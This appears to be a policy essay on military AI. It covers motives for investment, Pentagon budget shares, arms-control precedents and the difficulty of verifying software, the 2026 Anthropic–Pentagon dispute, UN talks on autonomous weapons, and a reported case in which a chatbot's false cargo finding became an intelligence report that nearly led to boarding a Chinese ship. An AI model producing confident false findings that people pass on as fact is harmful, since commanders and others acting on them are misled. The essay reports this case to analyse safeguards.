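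A government that wants to be safe and one that wants to stay ahead may respond differently when a rival offers equality. Suppose China proposed that both countries limit a certain kind of targeting software and let inspectors check it. A government that wanted only to be safe might accept, because neither side could then use the software against the other, but one that wanted to stay ahead would refuse, however good the inspections were, because the agreement would leave the two sides equal.

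The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) commits the United States to deterring China "through strength, not confrontation" and describes the goal in the western Pacific as a balance of power. It also promises continued American dominance in AI-enabled warfare. A government could pursue a balance in one region and superiority in one technology, but a Chinese planner reading these statements would have good reason to prepare for American superiority.

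Vice President JD Vance's argument is closer to fear. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security that disputes the race framing, quotes his warning that Americans who paused AI development for safety's sake might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Lawfare also reports that politicians and companies invoke the race with China to argue for light regulation of American AI firms. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation". Vance and Cruz may sincerely fear China, but the same argument also helps firms that want fewer rules, as the domestic politics model would predict.

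### Whether "arms race" is the right term

People have described AI as an arms race since at least 2015, when a group of researchers warned in an open letter that an arms race would follow if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In a 2019 Democratic presidential debate, Andrew Yang said the United States was at risk of "losing the AI arms race to China right now", a claim that Foreign Policy (2019) used as the starting point for an article.

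Scharre tests the term "arms race" against political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. Under that definition, two or more states of roughly comparable strength must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. Normal growth was 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race passed 10 percent and could reach 20 or 25. The growth also had to come from the rivalry, not from domestic forces.

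Scharre accepted that the United States and China were comparable rivals, but he found the spending far too small. He cited an estimate by Bloomberg Government that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. His more recent 1 percent is a rounder figure. (The American fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.)

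In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for fiscal 2027 for AI and for the networks that link the commands of the different services. Of this, $46 billion would pay for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned computing centres. The rest includes $6.8 billion to build AI into existing systems and workflows, $2.3 billion for Maven and a related targeting network, and $2.2 billion for research.

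| What is counted | Amount | Total budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and development, fiscal 2020 | $5 billion | just over $700 billion | 0.7% |
| AI and command networks, fiscal 2027 request | $58.5 billion | $1,450 billion | 4.0% |
| The same, without the AI Arsenal or any special funding | $12.5 billion | $1,100 billion | 1.1% |
| AI, command networks and all uncrewed systems, fiscal 2027 request | $112.5 billion | $1,450 billion | 7.8% |

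Scharre's 1 percent is therefore about right for the regular budget, but it is about a quarter of the share in the full request. Almost all of the difference comes from the AI Arsenal, which the Pentagon wants Congress to fund through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending with a simple majority. The 1.1 percent may be slightly high, since some of the remaining $12.5 billion could also depend on reconciliation. The 7.8 percent overstates AI's share because it includes drones that a person flies by remote control. The Pentagon also describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment, so one year's spending would be lower than the amount requested.

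Congress had not approved the special funding by mid-October 2026. The government was running on a stopgap law, and the prospects for a reconciliation bill were "tenuous", according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). The 4 percent figure is therefore based on funding the Pentagon wants but does not have.

Wallace's test gives a different result when applied to total military spending. The Pentagon's budget grew from $862 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1,009 billion in fiscal 2026, an increase of 17 percent before inflation, and the request for 2027 would add another 44 percent. Growth at those rates would exceed Wallace's threshold, though American spending was growing too slowly to do so when Scharre wrote. China's announced defence budget rose by 7.2 percent in 2025, as in each of the previous two years. Outside analysts think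 China spends more than it announces, but by the published figures only American spending is growing at the pace of an arms race.

Wallace's requirement that the rivalry cause the growth is harder to check. If American spending is rising because of industry or domestic politics, then even growth of 44 percent a year is not an arms race in his sense. So nobody can settle whether this is an arms race without first deciding why states invest.

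Small budget shares can also understate how widely the military uses AI, because software costs less than ships. The $2.3 billion for Maven and its related network is less than 0.2 percent of the request, yet every American combatant command uses Maven. Scharre doesn't treat low spending as proof of safety either. He prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, and he worries that people who believe they are in a race will skip tests.

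One of his examples has little to do with competition from a rival. During development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. Hegseth puts similar pressure on AI programmes in his memo, where he tells the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. An army could therefore rush an unsafe system into service to meet a budget deadline or follow an order, even if no rival was close to catching up.

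### Who is paid

The anthropologist Roberto González makes the best-known case that industry drives the spending. In *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024), written for the Costs of War project at Brown University, he found that five of the largest military and intelligence contracts won by big technology firms between 2018 and 2022 had a combined ceiling of at least $53 billion. He argues that venture capital firms, which need the companies they fund to grow quickly, have an interest in exaggerating what AI can do and the threat from China. He also argues that the rush leads the Pentagon to buy products before anyone has tested them properly.

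A contract ceiling is the most that an agency may order, and agencies often order far less. Several of the contracts were for cloud computing, which armed forces would need for payroll and email even without military AI. The figure shows that the technology firms have a large stake in defence, but it is a poor measure of what they earn from AI.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following month the US Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years. $200 million is small compared with the leading AI companies' revenues, so that sum alone is not a strong financial motive for them. Palantir depends much more on government work.

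CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, from a Washington think tank on European policy, accepts that profit drives innovation in AI but draws a different conclusion from González. It argues that "race" describes a commercial contest better than a military one, because the leading firms are competing for customers and market share and are not building weapons. The claim that they are not building weapons has become harder to defend since language models from Anthropic and xAI supported the air campaign against Iran. Most of the money in AI still comes from civilian customers, so the claim about commercial competition holds up better.

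Lobbying is harder to trace than contracts. American companies must disclose how much they spend on it and which subjects they raise, but not how much they spend on each subject. Outsiders can see that a firm lobbied on the defence budget without knowing whether the lobbying changed it. Some people who argue for faster adoption of military AI also have a financial interest in it, as Flournoy's disclosures about her work for defence companies showed.

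The Pentagon is open about wanting to help industry. Its budget slides say that more than half of the request, $756.8 billion, will go to new capabilities and create "hundreds of thousands of jobs". The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) labels the largest part of the drone programme, $16.9 billion, "Asset Purchases and Industrial Demand Signal". A demand signal is a promise of orders that persuades firms to build factories. It benefits the firms, but a state that expected a long war would also want those factories before the war began.

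Hegseth also said the department would "tap into hundreds of billions of dollars in private capital" flowing into American AI, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The more the armed forces rely on equipment that investors have paid for, the more those investors will care about future defence budgets.

In his memo, Hegseth told programme managers to buy systems with open, modular designs, so that another company can replace a part without help from the original contractor. A Pentagon captured by its contractors would be unlikely to give this order, because it hurts firms that profit from being irreplaceable. It is still unclear how strictly the department will apply it.

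Pressure also comes from inside the armed forces. Under the same memo, every military department and combatant command had 30 days to name at least three AI projects, and future funding decisions are to depend mainly on measures of each system's use and its effect on missions. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Officers who want to keep an exercise funded now have a reason to include AI whatever the enemy is doing, so the growth in users is weaker evidence of military need than it looks.

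### Whether the spending follows the threat

The Pentagon's programme for cheap drones, Replicator, can help test the security model because officials changed the reason for it. When they announced it in 2023, its purpose was to field large numbers of expendable drones against China. By 2025 it was struggling, without a permanent office or steady funding, and members of Congress were criticising its slow progress (Defense One, 2026). The Pentagon closed it late that year and moved its work into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

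The new group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that this was apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. Officials explaining the wider drone request to reporters pointed to the battlefield in Ukraine. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said that Ukraine could fight drone against drone, cheaply and in large numbers, and that the Pentagon had to learn to use this ability, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

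A sceptic could argue that the Pentagon found a new justification for the programme after the first one lapsed. A defender could reply that it learned from the war in Ukraine, as armies should. The defender's account better explains why the Pentagon wants drones, since both Ukraine and Russia had shown by then what cheap drones could do. But drones had been central to that war for years, so the war does not explain why the request rose 240-fold in a single budget. There is also no public evidence of a comparable jump in Chinese capabilities over the same months.

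The size of the overall budget had a more political origin. President Trump announced on 7 January 2026 that the 2027 military budget should be $1.5 trillion rather than $1 trillion, citing "troubled and dangerous times", and the detailed request followed in April. When a president sets the total first, officials have an incentive to find programmes to spend it on, and a small office with broad authority to buy new technology is well suited to that. This is an inference from the order of events, but presidents often set totals in advance, and planners may already have had the drone programme ready.

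The drone purchases only partly fit the stated threats. About a quarter of the $53.6 billion that the Pentagon wants for "drone dominance" would pay for a supply network of leased sites and container platforms to keep uncrewed systems working under attack. That would be useful in a war with China, where American bases would be far apart and within range of missiles. Another $14.4 billion is for defences against drones at more than 250 sites, and Iranian and other drone attacks have shown the need for them. But the emphasis on small aerial drones suits Ukraine better than the Pacific. Many of the drones used on the Ukrainian front line could not cross the Taiwan Strait, about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest.

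The AI Arsenal is harder to connect to any enemy. Officials justify it partly by the need to "win the AI arms race", but their most detailed argument is that different parts of the Pentagon waste money by buying clusters of AI chips separately, and that shared centres would cost less and work better. That could well be true, but a large company might give the same kind of reason for building its own data centre, and the argument would apply even if China had no military AI.

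Congress has treated the requests more cautiously than talk of a race would suggest. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group in its defence bill and called the plan to rely on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate committee's bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for the group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The committees object largely to how the Pentagon wants to get the money, which doesn't mean they doubt the threat, and another bill could still provide the rest. But the figures show that rules and rivalries within Congress can change the amount by tens of billions of dollars even when nothing has changed in China.

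In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said it would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones if the special funding failed, according to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026). Doing so would support the security model, because older programmes have powerful supporters in Congress and the armed services, but so far the Pentagon has only said it would consider the cuts. In September, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in today's American forces. Whatever the reasons for creating it, the command will have its own staff and budget to defend, including against a future government that wants fewer autonomous weapons.

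Comparing countries is less conclusive. Britain, France and India all invest in military AI, and each can point to a serious threat, but so could almost any state. French policy shows the wish for independence that the norms model predicts. The armed forces ministry set up its own AI agency in 2024 so that France would master the technology itself and not rely on foreign suppliers. Independence also has a security purpose, since a foreign supplier can refuse to sell or can limit how its customers use a product, as the Pentagon found in its dispute with Anthropic. Scharre adds an economic reason, arguing that the largest long-term gains from AI are likely to come from civilian productivity. A government may therefore support its AI industry through the defence budget when its real aim is economic growth.

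The best outside estimate of China's spending on military AI dates from 2021. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET studied Chinese military purchasing records and concluded that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. Most of the suppliers they identified were private technology companies founded after 2010, not the big state-owned arms makers. China therefore has its own firms with an interest in military AI, although they have less freedom than American ones to lobby in public. Without newer figures, outsiders can't tell whether Chinese spending rises in response to American spending.

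### Private gain and real threats

Defenders of the investment have a good reply to González: a threat can be real even if companies profit from fear of it and may exaggerate it. Evidence that Palantir or a venture capital fund gains from fear of China does not establish what China could do in a war over Taiwan, so a critic who claims the threat is invented has to examine the threat itself.

The motives can also combine, as Sagan recognised in the nuclear case. A contractor who wants to sell drones needs to point to a believable enemy, and a general who fears that enemy needs a contractor to build the drones and a politician to fund them.

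History suggests that neither a foreign threat nor the backing of interested groups is always enough on its own to sustain military spending. With the Soviet threat gone after the Cold War, American military spending fell by roughly a third in real terms from its 1980s peak, although the arms industry lobbied as hard as ever. Replicator stalled in 2025 because it lacked supporters in Congress and an office of its own, even though the Chinese threat that justified it remained. A far larger programme has since succeeded it, so such failures may not last long.

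How adoption could be reversed depends on whether a programme needs both a foreign threat and supporters at home, or only one of them. If it needs both, removing either could end it, but if either is enough, both would have to be removed. In that second case, an agreement with China would leave in place the programmes that contractors support, and stricter rules for contractors would leave in place those that generals want because they fear China.

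The remedies also differ in who can carry them out. If states invest because they fear a rival, each side needs a way to verify that the other has stopped, which requires the rival's consent and technical methods that hardly exist for software. A country can act against industry pressure by itself. Congress could require independent tests before large purchases, make the Pentagon publish what it pays for AI and how well the systems work, and restrict officials from moving straight to the firms they paid. A secretary of war could drop the rule that ties funding to usage as quickly as Hegseth introduced it.

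If states invest in military AI for prestige, the response should be to make restraint respectable. Sagan argued that Ukraine gave up its inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in the 1990s partly because its leaders wanted to look like responsible members of the international community. Ukraine also received money and security assurances, so it is hard to know how much reputation mattered. Russia's later invasions have made Ukraine's example less attractive to other governments.

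The American evidence best fits a mixture of motives. Fear of China and the lessons of Ukraine explain much of why the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons, while domestic politics explains more of how much it requests, when, and through which budget. If that is right, the United States could slow or shrink some programmes without Chinese agreement, particularly those justified mainly by efficiency or jobs. It would be much harder for the United States to give up programmes that respond to a specific Chinese capability unless China agreed to limits too.

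## What restraint and withdrawal have achieved

Armed forces have abandoned weapons before, some after years of heavy spending. These cases can test the claim that military AI is irreversible, but whether it can be reversed depends on how much of it a government is trying to give up.

### From one program to all military AI

The narrowest reversal is to switch off a single system, such as a program that flags suspicious ships. A government can drop one supplier and give the same work to another. It can stop using AI for one function, such as target selection, whoever makes the software. It can also renounce a class of weapon, such as drones that find and attack people without further orders. The broadest reversal would remove AI from all the armed forces' work, including administrative tasks such as payroll.

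Ending one program or supplier contract is weak evidence that military AI can be reversed more broadly. Closing Replicator, for example, did not end the Pentagon's work on cheap drones, and an army that changes its supplier of language models may use as much AI as before.

A failed attempt to give up one AI system can be more informative, since an army that could not work without one translation program could not give up all AI either. A slow change of supplier does not show that kind of dependence, because much of the delay may come from integrating the replacement, and an army that gave up the function altogether would not need one.

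A broad reversal can be hopeless even when a narrow one is possible, as CNAS concluded about bans on military AI. No major military power has publicly tried to give up AI altogether, so nobody has directly tested whether a broad reversal is possible.

### Five weapons that states agreed to limit

| Weapon | What states gave up | How far adoption had gone | How others checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
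| Biological weapons | Development, production and stockpiles (1972) | Large American and Soviet programmes | No inspectors | Still in force, but the Soviet Union cheated for decades |
| Anti-ballistic missiles | Nationwide missile defences (1972) | Early deployment | Satellites | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km (1987) | Hundreds in the field on each side | Inspectors on site | Both sides destroyed theirs; the United States left in 2019 |
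| Blinding lasers | Lasers designed to blind people permanently (1995) | Prototypes and first sales | No inspectors | Still in force, with no known large-scale use |
| Anti-personnel mines | Use, production and stockpiles (1997) | Tens of millions in the ground and in depots | States' annual reports and campaigners' monitoring | Still in force, but five European states have left |

Biological weapons are the clearest case of a state giving up something it had already built. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before any treaty required it, although the army had tested germs, built a factory and filled munitions. Germs work slowly and can spread to the attacker's own side, and the United States already had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press credits the 1972 ban to fear and to pressure from scientists and governments. Fear probably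 helped, but people feared nuclear weapons at least as much and no comparable ban followed, so the low military value of germs seems important too.

The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

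In the repeated game described earlier, if cheating takes 20 years to discover, restraint is the better choice only for a state that values next year nearly 97 percent as much as this year, or more. Few governments are that patient, yet the United States did not rebuild its germ weapons even after it learned that Moscow had cheated. The most likely explanation is that the game's payoffs don't fit this case, because American officials thought the country was better off without germ weapons whatever Moscow did.

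The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also led the United States to abandon a working system. The treaty let each country keep a small defence. The United States finished its site in North Dakota in 1975 but closed it within months because Soviet missiles could have overwhelmed it, while the Soviet Union kept its own. Both sides checked compliance by satellite, which worked because missile defence needs enormous radars. American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and dismantled the radar. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew because it wanted defences against smaller states with missiles.

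The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed closer inspection. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which it allowed (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the treaty, which collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

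Blinding lasers are the closest parallel to AI in one respect, because armies kept the underlying technology when the weapon was banned. Soldiers still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. States also acted before any army had come to depend on blinding lasers, though a Chinese company was already offering one for export. It is hard to know how much difference the ban made, since armies had other ways of disabling soldiers and might never have bought many of these lasers.

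Mines were already cheap, useful and common when states banned them by treaty. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, which shows that armies can give up a weapon they have used for generations. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left, because they feared a Russian invasion and wanted mines to slow it. Ukraine had announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no procedure for this.

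These five cases leave out attempts that failed almost at once. In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned bombing from balloons for five years. Several major powers refused to renew the ban in 1907, and air raids became routine in the First World War.

In several of these cases, restraint was as reversible as adoption. The five European states gave up mines for at least a decade, then reversed that decision when the threat grew. A government that removed AI from its targeting staff could likewise restore it before a war, probably faster than Poland can rebuild a stock of mines.

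### How well military AI fits these precedents

In their 2022 CNAS study, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth distinguish whether states want to limit a weapon from whether they could make the limit work. States are more likely to want to limit a weapon that has little military value, seems especially cruel or makes crises more dangerous. A limit is easier to keep if it is clearly defined, each side can see whether the others comply, and only a few states have to agree.

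Militaries are less likely to give up most current uses of AI because they are militarily useful. After the air campaign against Iran, few general staffs would think targeting software has as little military value as anthrax. A machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself is a better candidate for a ban because it would also endanger its owner.

Clear limits are harder to define for software than for objects. Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every strike, and an officer approves 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. The officer has formally made every decision but may have checked nothing. Negotiators could set a minimum time or list the evidence an officer must see, but a commander under fire would have strong reasons to ignore both. The blinding-laser ban avoids some of this trouble because it depends on what a weapon's designers intended. That test works less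 well for AI, since a program built to count trucks can also find them for a missile.

Verification is the largest obstacle. Fujimoto and Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers are trying to understand what happens inside neural networks, but their methods don't yet give answers that experts everywhere would accept.

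Suppose a state owns 1,000 drones and has put forbidden software on 50 of them. Inspectors who check 60 drones at random have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If the forbidden item were a warhead, that chance of being caught would be a strong deterrent. But a technician can delete software before the inspectors arrive and reinstall it after they leave, so even a perfect inspection of all 1,000 drones would be good evidence only of what was on them that day.

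Countries have also failed to agree on inspections for biological weapons. Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons: the work involves private companies as well as governments, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the research also has peaceful uses. All three apply to AI. They expect software to be harder still, because it is intangible and changes quickly. If negotiators take five years to define a forbidden program, that kind of program may no longer be in use when they finish.

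One alternative is to monitor computing power, since inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power correlates more closely with danger in military AI than in AI generally, but they offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. Satellites could easily see the large computing centres the Pentagon wants to build, though not what runs inside them. A model that recognises tanks would be harder to monitor because it can run on a small chip inside a drone.

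Inspectors could learn more by examining the models, training data and records of use. But an army that shared these files might show its enemy which targets it had chosen and how to fool its sensors. Critics of arms control have long argued that the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a state to attack. A weapon could instead keep a sealed electronic record of each human approval, which inspectors would open only after a suspicious strike. This would reveal less in advance, but it could prove only that somebody pressed a button. A state could also keep a second set of weapons without recorders.

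In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued from nuclear history that norms and institutions can slow the spread of a weapon even when states want it, and that small groups of experts can start this process. But he also argued that complex military systems will have accidents their operators cannot foresee, so promises of meaningful human control are inadequate. If he is right, states could comply with a treaty on human control and still suffer the disasters it was meant to prevent.

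Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for full AI arms control. In the meantime, they favour confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion through openness without setting limits. For example, two states might exchange their rules for testing autonomous drones or announce large exercises in advance. Neither side gives up a weapon, so these measures need less verification, but they are also not evidence that either side could give one up.

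### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most prominent attempt in 2026 to remove an AI product from an armed force began with a disagreement over two uses of Anthropic's model, Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, a few months after awarding Anthropic its contract, the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which it said Claude could not yet carry out reliably.

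The restriction on autonomous warfare existed only in the contract and had the same weakness as an arms-control treaty without inspectors. The court found that Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier but would not drop the two bans. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation.

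Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon notified Anthropic on 4 March. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company on defence work, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports. That put the deadline around the end of August.

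The Pentagon missed the deadline. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that everything in Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that several people familiar with the work gave the BBC a different account. They said staff had still been using Claude the week before for intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. The two accounts could both be true if most of Maven had switched early while some users kept access to Claude, but neither side has published records that would settle the question.

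Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at CSET, told the BBC that the delay showed these systems are "not just plug and play". The Pentagon had made removal harder by relying on one model, a choice Michael called a mistake. Vetting Anthropic for security clearance had taken 18 months, so a government with a single cleared supplier may be unable to replace it quickly. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir sells Maven to the Pentagon, so he had an interest in saying this.

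Removing Claude took about seven months, during a war, and finished roughly five weeks late. This is good evidence that a military can replace a language model deep inside one of its systems, though slowly. But other companies' models replaced Claude, so the removal provides almost no evidence about whether a military can give up AI. To learn whether analysts could work without such models, the Pentagon would have had to leave some teams with none and compare their results.

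The dispute also did not settle whether the Pentagon will use language models in autonomous weapons. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology to direct such weapons or to carry out mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it had rejected from another company, though the exact wording may differ. Suppliers can keep AI out of a military function by refusing to provide it only if every capable supplier refuses and the Pentagon cannot build the system itself.

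The courts have split over the designation because Hegseth used two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled against the government under the first, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. It also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The challenge under the second law went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. It held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product, in the law's sense, by training limits into it, even without bad intentions. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

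On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the petition was still pending, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought the court would probably grant it. For now, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its systems and defence contracts.

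Other parts of the government may be moving back towards the company, although Trump's February order described a permanent break. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun offering a cybersecurity model to vetted public-sector teams through Amazon's cloud service for the US government.

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The main international talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human approval once someone has activated them. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one government can block a new rule.

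Its review conference ended in Geneva in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Members agreed to spend two years drawing up an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, but did not agree on whether it will be binding. A group of government experts will recommend its legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports.

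The mandate is still a step forward after more than ten years of talks. Before the conference, the expert group had agreed on elements of a possible text, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). But even a strong treaty would cover only part of military AI. A ban on weapons that attack without approval would probably not cover Maven, which leaves the formal decision to a person, and GenAI.mil would be well outside the ban's scope.

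InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former officers want states to prepare for talks outside the consensus rule. Supporters of the mine ban did this in the 1990s, when the same convention produced only weak limits. They got a treaty with real obligations, but the largest military powers stayed out. A treaty on autonomous weapons might go the same way. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, but the rules would matter most for the few countries building the most advanced systems.

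The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) runs a broader forum, the Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, which first met in Geneva in March 2025. Diplomats, military officers, companies and researchers meet there to discuss military uses of AI, including those outside weapons. The conference can help them agree on terms and share methods, but it cannot make rules.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in May 2026, and on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now works for OpenAI, urged American negotiators in November to consider what information they could expect in return for what they shared.

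An incident channel is easier to agree on than a ban because neither country has to give up a system. Its value would depend on what each side could explain. Fujimoto and Benz cite the AI policy researcher Chris Meserole, who argues that an AI accident that looks like an attack would be exceedingly hard to de-escalate. Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing within minutes that a drone had malfunctioned, but Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it, perhaps before American engineers knew the cause.

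## False warnings, faster decisions and trust in machine output

An incident channel between Washington and Beijing can help only after someone notices a mistake, and several people can rely on a machine's mistake before then. The software produces something false, an operator accepts it, colleagues receive it as an ordinary report, and a commander acts before anyone checks the original data. In spring 2026, months before the two governments announced their channel, one such mistake apparently reached the preparation stage of an armed operation.

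### The report about a Chinese ship

CNN first reported on 18 September 2026 that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, wrongly stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). CNN's account depends on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it.

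The error began with the ship's cargo manifest. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had produced intelligence about the manifest, and a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. According to the Hindustan Times, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says instead that the analyst gave the chatbot both kinds of information. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because a tool that searches secret files by itself needs different safeguards from one that sees only what a person gives it. CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

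The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable. CHIP.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) compares the process to laundering. Someone who reads an answer in a chat window knows that a chatbot wrote it, but the next reader sees a finished report from an analyst and loses that reason to doubt it, even if nobody has lied.

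Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four people told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely, discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, and found the mistake. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was.

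Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* and TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* both report that the officials went back to the original data, where, according to Perfil, they found inconsistencies. Nobody has explained why the officials looked when they did. Every boarding may require a last review of the evidence, in which case a safeguard worked, although very late, or one officer may have happened to be suspicious, in which case the military was lucky. According to TechRadar, there is also no public information on what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

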